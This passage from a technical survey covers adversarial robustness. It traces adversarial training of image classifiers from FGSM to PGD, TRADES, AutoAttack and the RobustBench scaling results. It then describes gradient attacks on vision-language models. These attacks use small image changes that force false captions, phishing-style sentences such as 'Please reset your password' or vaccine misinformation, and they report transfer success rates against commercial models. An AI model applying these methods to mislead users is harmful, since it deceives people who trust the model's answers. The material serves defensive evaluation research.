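| Predictive but fragile features (Ilyas and colleagues) | Networks learn correct classes from seemingly mislabelled images; attacks transfer | Some adversarial examples fool only one network |
| Superposition (Gorton and Lewis; Stevinson and colleagues) | An attack disturbs unrelated classes; transfer depends on how networks arrange their features | The share of vulnerability it causes in full-size networks is unknown |

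These explanations also lead to different expectations about defence. If overfitting tilts the boundary, better regularisation might make a network robust without making it less accurate. Stevinson and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, because stronger weight decay made their vision transformer use fewer dimensions, and feature overlap then predicted attacks on it better. If networks rely on fragile features because those features are useful, a robust network must give up some clean accuracy. Gorton and Lewis also expect a loss of accuracy, because a network with less superposition can represent fewer features. The improvement in clean error on MNIST doesn't fit that expectation well, but MNIST is a simple task on which even a small network is over 99% accurate.

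## How did adversarial training develop for image classifiers?

The 2014 experiments did not settle whether training on a one-step attack would work for large photographs, or whether it would stop attacks that take more than one step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested both on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The training worked on large photographs but gave almost no protection against attacks that took several small steps.

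### Why one step was not enough

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on batches of 32 images, half of which they replaced with adversarial versions. They drew a new radius for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at a single radius became robust only at that radius. Their main attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. At 4/255, this attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 78.4% on clean images to 27.2%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 74.0% under the same attack and 77.6% on clean images.

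When the researchers repeated the same attack in steps of 1/255, nearly all of the gain disappeared. Accuracy at 4/255 was 7.5% for the adversarially trained network and 5.5% for the ordinary one. They also tried training on the multi-step attack, but this took a lot of computation and did not help. They suspected that this kind of training would need much larger networks.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with plain FGSM, it was more accurate on images attacked at 8/255 (88.7%) than on clean images (76.6%). FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a single step leaves a simple pattern that depends on that label. The network had apparently learned to identify the label from the pattern, an effect they called label leaking. It vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label or took many steps, presumably because the resulting patterns were less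 predictable. They also found that the MNIST network from 2014 had leaked 79 labels among its 10,000 test digits, too few for anyone to have noticed.

One-step training can also fail suddenly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) follows a network during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the training data, the network's accuracy on FGSM images jumps, including on test images, while its accuracy against an attack with ten small steps collapses. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the attack, whereas in ordinary overfitting it fits its training images too closely.

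For example, suppose the loss rises over the first 3/255 of the attack direction but has fallen again by the time the perturbation reaches 8/255. FGSM takes a single step of 8/255 and produces a harmless image, while an attack with smaller steps can stop near the peak. FGSM training uses only images from the full step, so it doesn't penalise such peaks.

One-step training remains attractive because it takes little compute. *Fast is better than free* (2020), the paper that named catastrophic overfitting, recommends testing some training images with a multi-step attack during training and stopping if accuracy drops suddenly. The step size also matters. With a radius of 8/255, steps above 11/255 ended in 0% robust accuracy. A step can be larger than the radius if the attack starts from a random point and clips the result. Researchers are still debating the cause of catastrophic overfitting,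 which *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes to drift in the network's weights.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from what a robust network should achieve and derived the training method from that. Write θ for the weights, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation. The goal is

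$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the radius can fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network. FGSM approximates it crudely by treating the loss as linear.

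Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) instead. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from its original, and keep all values in the range of a valid image.
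5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where Π is the clipping, or projection. Take a pixel with a value of 120, a radius of 8 and a step of 2. Its value must stay between 112 and 128. If it starts at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 125 and 127, and then clipping holds it at 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the pixel turns back, which FGSM's single step can't do. The training algorithm then updates the weights using the final images and their correct labels, and it attacks the next batch with the new weights.

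PGD could still get stuck at a poor local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find anything much worse than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD should therefore resist all such attackers. The experiments support this conjecture but don't prove it, and the researchers acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist.

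Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Some small networks trained against PGD learned only to give every image the same label. A robust network must give the same label to every point in a small box around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes than separating the images alone. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues therefore made a standard residual network ten times wider. The need for larger networks may also explain why Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from multi-step training.

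The wide network was trained on CIFAR-10 against an attack that took seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. Transfer attacks reduced accuracy less. It was 64.2% on seven-step images made on a separately trained copy and 86.0% on those made on an ordinarily trained network. On MNIST, a network trained at a radius of 0.3 had 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

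The researchers considered the CIFAR-10 result significant but far from satisfactory. They published their code and invited others to attack the networks. The invitation mattered because the network's accuracy had dropped by four points when the attack went from seven steps to 20, and nobody knew how much further a better attack could lower it.

### How tests became stricter

Many other defences from this period had better reported results and needed much less computation, but they had often been tested with attacks that couldn't work. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels before classifying the image. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient for the original pixels is zero. This gives FGSM and PGD no direction to move in, and the measured robust accuracy is close to the clean accuracy. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker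 can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. Hiding useful gradients in this way is called gradient masking.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) groups such defences by how they disrupt the gradient. Some shatter it through operations like rounding or through numerical instability. Some randomise the network or its input, so the gradient from one run does not reliably predict the gradient in the next. Others pass the image through many rounds of computation, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

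Athalye and colleagues found a way around each of these defences. An attacker can substitute a smooth approximation for the step that shatters gradients, average the gradient over many random runs, or rewrite a long computation so that its gradient remains usable. These are adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. They are the best test available, but each takes expert work and two teams may design different ones, which makes defences hard to compare.

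AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), is a standard test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary classification loss, cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR is the same attack with a different loss, which depends on ratios between the differences in the label scores. A defence can flatten cross-entropy by multiplying all its scores by a large number, but these ratios don't change.
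- FAB looks for the smallest change that takes the image across the boundary to another label.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is stricter than taking the lowest of the four accuracies. For example, if two attacks each leave a network with 50% accuracy but succeed on different images, its robust accuracy is below 50%.

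RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its paper, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, explains that researchers had written over 2,000 papers on the subject by about 2020, and it was unclear which methods worked. The leaderboard's main list uses CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. To prevent the most common kinds of masking, RobustBench excludes models that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop while classifying an image. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack result.

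On RobustBench's list, three defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies below 0.3%, despite clean accuracies of 89% to 94%. The model of Mądry and colleagues does far better, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%, less than two points below the result they reported themselves.

For large networks whose only defence is adversarial training, stronger tests have lowered AutoAttack's accuracy figure by less than 0.1 points in most cases. The drop is often larger when researchers have added another component to an adversarially trained network. One 2021 model, with a component based on differential equations, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when it was also tested on adversarial images made by attacking the network it was built from, which scored 66.56% without the component.

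The apparent gain from MeanSparse (2024) also disappeared under a stronger attack. MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small variations in its features. It raised the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack that approximates the gradient of the new component lowered it to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, another MeanSparse model's accuracy on RobustBench fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, which is also slightly below that of the unmodified network.

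### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The network of Mądry and colleagues lost about eight points of clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that some loss can be unavoidable, even with unlimited training data. Their argument uses an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones.

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak features.

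An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 moves the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, and their average now gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack, but it must give up the last five points of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved a general limit for this task. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most

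$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 1% clean error can't exceed 19% robust accuracy. The weak features are predictive but fragile, like those Ilyas and colleagues later looked for in photographs.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the designer control over this exchange. They split robust error into two parts: images that the network gets wrong without any attack, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. Their training loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

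$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here p_θ(x) is the set of probabilities the network gives to the labels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image, and the second rewards giving the same answer, right or wrong, on the attacked image. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

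Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 90% on a clean picture of a dog and 60% on the attacked version, with the rest going to "cat". The first term is −log 0.9, or 0.11, and the KL term is 0.23. With β = 5, the total is about 1.24, most of it from the change in the answer. The loss of Mądry and colleagues uses only the attacked picture, so it would be −log 0.6, or 0.51.

On RobustBench, the TRADES model has 53.08% robust accuracy, nine points higher than the 44.04% of the model of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower, at 84.92% against 87.14%. The comparison isn't quite exact, because the radius for TRADES was 0.031, or 7.9/255, and the two models may also differ in other details of their training.

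Later results weakened the case for a fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The clearest comparison on the leaderboard comes from a 2020 paper in which researchers trained the same large architecture with and without extra images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. In the artificial task, more data would never raise both, because the features themselves create the conflict. Much of the early loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 must therefore have come from too little data rather than an inherent conflict. From 2021, researchers also used image generators to produce millions of synthetic training images, which removed the need for more photographs.

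| Model on RobustBench (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Larger network, no extra images, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Same network, extra images, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Larger network, 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
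| Larger network, 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network in the last row is only about one point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network in the first. This comparison understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without extra images. The best ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% on CIFAR-10, so the loss is probably closer to six points than to one. *VanillaBench* (2026) addresses this problem by collecting the clean accuracies of ordinarily trained models, including models with the same architectures as those on RobustBench.

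Combining an ordinary network with a robust one can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. One RobustBench entry from 2024 mixes the outputs of two such networks and reaches 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. However, the user must run both networks on every image, and the mixture is a few points less robust than the best single network.

### How far could scale go?

By 2023, much of the progress in the best CIFAR-10 models had come from larger networks and more synthetic images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could improve robustness. Compute is a serious limit, because the ten-step attack that had become usual in training makes each step take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

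They trained eight networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of different quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is 0 for a perfect match. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect images, their main formula predicts the loss L of a network with N parameters and D training images as

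$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B}{D^{q}}+E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same however large the compute budget is. Both B and E are higher when the images are worse. As researchers had already found with language models, the best way to use extra computation was to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, at least when the images were good.

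The formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using the same amount of computation, and gained about one point of robust accuracy. Their largest model reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record.

According to the forecast, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. The study's best model had used a little over 10²¹. The forecast is uncertain because it extrapolates across so many orders of magnitude and assumes that the training method and type of network stay the same. But even if the exact figure is wrong, scaling alone would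 require an impractical amount of computation.

A limit below 100% suggested that some attacked images might no longer show their original class. To check, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best model. Their accuracy was about 25 points lower than on the clean versions of the same images. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, they would have averaged 90.46% over the full test set, close to the predicted limit. GPT-4, given the same task, would have scored 85.31%.

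The team judged 727 of the images invalid because neither the people nor GPT-4 could reliably recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. So at 8/255 on 32 × 32 pixel images, an attack on a robust network can change what a person sees, which does not fit well with the usual definition of an adversarial example.

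The match between 90.46% and the ceiling is suggestive, but it rests on three researchers who worked on the project. Bartoldson and colleagues pointed out that the comparison also favours people, since the attack targeted the network. An attack designed against human vision might fool people more often. It is unclear how many invalid images other benchmarks contain, especially those with larger pictures or smaller radii.

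### The leaderboard in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, the model of Bartoldson and colleagues still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list with 73.71%, and the list had no entries from 2025 or 2026. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, likewise counts 98 robust models on the list, all from 2018 to 2024. This doesn't mean that research on robust classifiers stopped, since authors choose whether to submit their models. But the best verified result, which had risen by almost 30 points in about seven years, hasn't improved for two. One plausible reason, based on the scaling study, is that each further point takes far more computation than the last.

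The usual radius on ImageNet is 4/255, half the radius used on CIFAR-10, and the images are much larger. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), seven of the top 24 models on the ImageNet list in February 2025 were versions of just two networks, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, or used their trained weights. Both networks were trained against PGD with only three steps, presumably to limit computation. Models of this kind reach just under 60% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that AdvXL, a method that trains on web-scale collections of images and captions, beat the previous record by 11.4 points, reaching about 71%.

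## How do small image changes mislead vision-language models?

The gradient attacks that fool image classifiers also work on vision-language models. None of the models in this section has a known adversarial defence, though the makers of commercial models may use undisclosed protections. A classifier returns one set of label scores, so those scores are the obvious place to compute the loss. In a generative vision-language model, an image encoder produces vectors and a language model turns them into text, so an attack can compute its loss on either the vectors or the text.

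### Loss on the text or on the embedding

An attack on the text uses the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write x for the image, δ for the perturbation, z for the user's prompt and y₁ to y_m for the tokens of the answer. The loss is

$$L_{\text{text}}(\delta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{m}\log p\big(y_l \mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1},\,z,\,x+\delta\big).$$

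In an untargeted attack, y is a correct caption, and the attacker raises the loss to make that caption unlikely. In a targeted attack, y is the sentence the attacker wants the model to produce, and the attacker lowers the loss. In both cases, the attacker needs the weights of the whole system because the gradient has to pass back through the language model and the encoder to reach the pixels.

An attack on the embedding ignores the text. If v is the encoder and x_t is a picture that the attacker wants the model to "see", the loss is

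$$L_{\text{emb}}(\delta) = \lVert v(x+\delta) - v(x_t)\rVert_2^2,$$

and the attacker lowers it. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces x_t with the original image x and raises the distance instead. This requires only the encoder's weights. It also doesn't depend on the user's question, because the encoder's output is already wrong before the language model reads the prompt. The disadvantage for the attacker is less control: they can choose which picture to imitate but not the words of the answer.

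Zini and colleagues found that attacking a model through its encoder alone takes less computation than attacking the full model. On a processor with 80 GB of memory, computing gradients through the full model used 44–47% of the memory, while computing them through the encoder alone used 13–16%. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the encoder attack produced an adversarial image in about 100 seconds, whereas the full-model attack ran for over 20 minutes without success. That timing comes from one model and compares a finished attack with an unfinished one, so it doesn't give a reliable ratio. Earlier research had shown that attacks through the full model can work.

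A larger radius made the targeted attack much more successful only on the Qwen model. When Zini and colleagues raised the radius from about 13/255 to 51/255, success rose from 9% to 25% on Qwen but only from 41% to 46% on Granite-Vision, and it stayed near 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Even the smaller radius is large, so these results can't show whether the models are vulnerable to changes that nobody would notice.

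### False captions for honest users

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) provides the clearest early evidence on imperceptible changes. Schlarmann and Hein considered an honest user and a malicious third party, while other researchers at the time were studying users who alter an image to get harmful output from a model. The third party posts a slightly altered picture, the user asks an assistant about it, and the assistant repeats a false claim or sends the user to a malicious website. The user has little reason to doubt the answer, because the assistant is usually reliable and the picture looks normal.

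The attack fits this scenario only if the change is hard to see, so they used radii of 1/255 and 4/255. They attacked the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo model with access to all its weights. They ran 500 steps of APGD, a variant of PGD, on the text loss for 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Two datasets test captioning, scored with CIDEr, and two test answers to questions about images.

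| Task | Clean images | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA questions (accuracy) | 34.72% | 1.92% | 1.14% |
| VizWiz questions (accuracy) | 17.94% | 3.05% | 2.06% |

For comparison, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled the correct COCO captions among the images and got an average score of 3.01. At 4/255, the model's captions therefore scored lower than correct captions of other pictures. At 1/255, its answers were often fluent but wrong. For example, it described a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. At 4/255, some captions broke down into repeated words, which would make a user suspicious.

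The targeted attack had to make the model output an exact sentence. With "Please reset your password" as the target, it succeeded on 51.66% of the images at 1/255 and on all of them at 4/255. A false caption about side effects after vaccination was harder to force, with success rates of 4.0% at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. That caption has eight words instead of four, but if every word were equally hard to force, doubling the length would square the success rate at 1/255, to about 27%. The actual rate was much lower, so something besides length must matter, perhaps how natural the sentence is as a caption.

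OpenFlamingo can also take a few example images with captions before the image it describes. Four clean examples gave no real protection against the password sentence, which still appeared 53.2% of the time at 1/255. When the attacker could alter the examples too, the rate rose to 86%.

Forcing the model to give a chosen answer took many more steps than spoiling its answer. In a smaller test on 100 images at 1/255, ten steps cut the caption score to 38.57, but the targeted attack never succeeded with so few. Its success rate was 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. This makes the apparent resistance of Phi-3.5-Vision less convincing, because Zini and colleagues stopped after 50 steps. They used a different loss, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but a longer attack would be a fairer test.

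These experiments show what an attacker with full access can do to one open model. The attacker also computed each image for the exact prompt the model then received, but a real user might ask something else. The experiments do not show whether an attacker could do the same without the weights.

### Attacks with limited access

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed an attacker who can send images to a model and read its answers but can't see its weights. They tested six open models at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and tried to make each one describe a randomly chosen scene instead of the real image.

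The attack first made adversarial images on public surrogate models such as CLIP. One version moved the image's embedding towards the embedding of the target sentence. Another used an image generator to draw the sentence, then moved the image's embedding towards that of the drawing. On one CLIP surrogate, the altered image had a similarity of 0.570 with the sentence in the first version and 0.302 in the second, but the second version transferred better to all six models. The drawing itself had a similarity of only 0.313 with the sentence, so an altered image that scores far higher has probably exploited quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share.

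Zhao and colleagues then improved the images by querying the target model. They sent it many slightly different versions, measured how similar each answer was to the target sentence, and used the differences to estimate a gradient. Each estimate took 100 queries. The table gives the average similarity between the model's answer and the target sentence, measured with CLIP text encoders.

| Model | Clean image | Transfer only | Transfer and queries |
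|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

These scores are not success rates, since an answer about the unaltered picture already scores about 0.4 against an unrelated sentence. LLaVA's score of 0.400 after transfer therefore means the attack had almost no effect. Queries raised it to 0.542, a real increase but still well below BLIP's 0.846. BLIP may have been an easy target because the researchers also used it as a surrogate.

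A year later, *Chain of Attack* (2024) reported that larger models were harder to fool when the attacker had no access to their weights, and that causing an unrelated answer was much easier than causing a chosen one. The second finding agrees with the white-box results, but the first is less certain. MiniGPT-4 was the largest of the six models above, yet transfer attacks shifted its answers more than those of Img2Prompt, which is about an eighth of its size. In a more recent test, an attack succeeded on 82.1% of images against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 82.3% against the 72-billion-parameter version, which is consistent with a weakness in the encoder rather than in the language model.

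### Do the attacks reach commercial models?

Early transfer attacks barely worked on commercial systems. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, 2025) tried the transfer method of Zhao and colleagues on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, and it succeeded at most 2% of the time, even at a radius of 16/255. Their own attack, which they tested on 100 images at three radii, did far better. It used several public CLIP models together and compared parts of the pictures as well as whole ones, so that the change would carry details that many encoders recognise.

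| Radius | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1. On Claude 3.7, it succeeded 35% of the time with extended reasoning and 37% without. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning gave no protection because it happens in text, after the encoder has processed the image.

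Several groups reported high attack success rates on newer models in 2026. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Yuan, Mao and colleagues tested 15 models from seven developers. They used only CLIP surrogates, but their attack beat earlier methods on most of the open models tested, including some with encoders from other families. A non-CLIP encoder therefore doesn't make a model safe by itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

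Jia, Qin and colleagues report the most recent measurements in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). In August 2026, they tested five commercial models on 1,000 pairs of pictures at 16/255, comparing their attack with two earlier ones, M-Attack-v2 (a successor to the attack of Li and colleagues) and MPCAttack.

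| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | Attack of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The new attack succeeded against the August models 66.7% of the time on average. It had averaged 75.0% on six slightly older commercial models, but Jia and colleagues had used those models to choose some of the attack's settings, so the August models are the fairer test.

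The earlier attacks suggest that the GPT models became harder to fool. With the same images and success criterion, MPCAttack succeeded on 45.3% of images against GPT-5.5 and 31.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The new attack's success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was higher than MPCAttack's against GPT-5.5, so a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to the next one. Gemini showed no such improvement, as MPCAttack's success rate rose from 67.3% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 71.3% on 3.7 Flash.

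Claude models seemed the most resistant in early 2025, but they have since lost that advantage. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded 29% of the time on Claude 3.5. When Jia and colleagues ran it on Claude Opus 4.8, it succeeded 53.5% of the time, even under a stricter criterion. Some of the rise may be due to Jia and colleagues using five surrogate models instead of three. Still, a low success rate on one version of a commercial model is weak evidence that the next version will resist the attack.

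All these attacks compute a separate change for each image. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) instead computes a single change that can be added to many images. On images not used to compute that change, the attack's success rate was 23.7 points higher than the best earlier method's on GPT-4o and 19.9 points higher on Gemini 2.0.

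Ordinary image processing weakens the attacks but doesn't stop them. In a test of 100 pairs on six commercial models, Jia and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that smooths each pixel using its neighbours lowered it to 60.5%. The effect of compression varied widely among older models. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), Li and colleagues' attack still succeeded on 60% of compressed images against GPT-4o but only 9% against Claude 3.5.

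In all these studies, the researchers measured the success of their own attacks. A public competition could provide a more independent check. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes one, but that competition tested two driving models, allowed visible text in the images and used a composite score, so it doesn't show how current general-purpose models respond to small image changes.

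### What the success rates measure

The 95% success rate on GPT-4o and the 100% that Schlarmann and Hein achieved on OpenFlamingo measure very different things.

| Study | Access to the target | Radius | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | All weights | 1/255 and 4/255 | Answer contains the exact target sentence |
| Zini and colleagues | Encoder weights | About 13/255 and above | A judge model finds the same meaning as the target |
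| Zhao and colleagues | Answers only | 8/255 | Text similarity, with no threshold |
| Li and colleagues | None while making the image | 4/255 to 16/255 | Judged similarity above 0.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | None while making the image | 16/255 | Judged similarity above 0.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | None while making the image | 16/255 | Judged similarity of at least 0.5 |

In the commercial tests, the model under attack describes both the altered image and the target picture, which is what the attacker wants it to see. GPT-4o then rates how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.3 is lenient, so Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture with several keywords and counted how many appeared in the answer. At 16/255, 82% of GPT-4o's answers matched at least one keyword and 54% matched at least half, but only 13% matched them all. If the target picture shows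 a child eating cake, an answer about a child at a table would match one keyword but miss most of the scene.

The 0.5 threshold is stricter, and chance matches seem to be rare. With the same pictures and judge, the weakest attack that Jia and colleagues tested had an average success rate of just 0.1% on the six older commercial models. But a successful attack needn't reproduce the target in detail. The average similarity for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.51, barely above the threshold. These results are good evidence that an attacker can often change the apparent subject of a picture, but they don't show that the attacker can control what a commercial model writes about it.

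Results also depend on the choice of images. Against the same six models, Jia and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 85.5% on 100 image pairs and 75.0% on 1,000. Small differences between studies are therefore hard to interpret, especially since Li and colleagues' main results come from 100 images.

The radius is the biggest reason for caution. An attentive user could already notice a change of 4/255, and 16/255 is four times as large. Zhao and colleagues tried radii from 2/255 to 64/255 on one model. As the radius grew, image quality kept falling while the effect on the answer levelled off, so they settled on 8/255. At 4/255, the 2025 attack succeeded on about a quarter of images against GPT-4o and almost never against Claude 3.5. The main results from 2026 all use 16/255, so they don't show whether newer attacks work on commercial models when the change is hard to see.

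### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that images optimised to defeat safety training transferred poorly across more than 40 vision-language models. This is compatible with the commercial results because those attacks had a different goal. A model will misdescribe a picture if it processes misleading visual information as usual, whereas a jailbreak has to change how the model behaves. Researchers also judge a jailbreak by what the model writes in response to a request, rather than by whether its description resembles a target. Finally, it is harder to make an image that works for many different requests than one that imitates a single picture.

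According to Schlarmann and Hein, early work on images that cause harmful output allowed changes of 16/255 or more, and some of it set no limit. The attacks on commercial models allowed no larger changes than this early work did, so a smaller radius probably isn't the explanation.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest another reason why some attacks transfer between models better than others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared changes to the input image with changes to the vectors inside a network. Changes to the image could fool other classifiers, but changes to the internal vectors showed little or no transfer. Separately trained networks receive the same pixels but arrange their internal vectors differently. If this also holds for vision-language models, an image that several encoders mistake for another scene has a good chance of misleading a new encoder in the same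 way. An image tuned to produce a particular response from one language model depends on how that model processes its encoder's vectors, which may be quite different in another system.

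## How is CLIP's image encoder made robust by fine-tuning?

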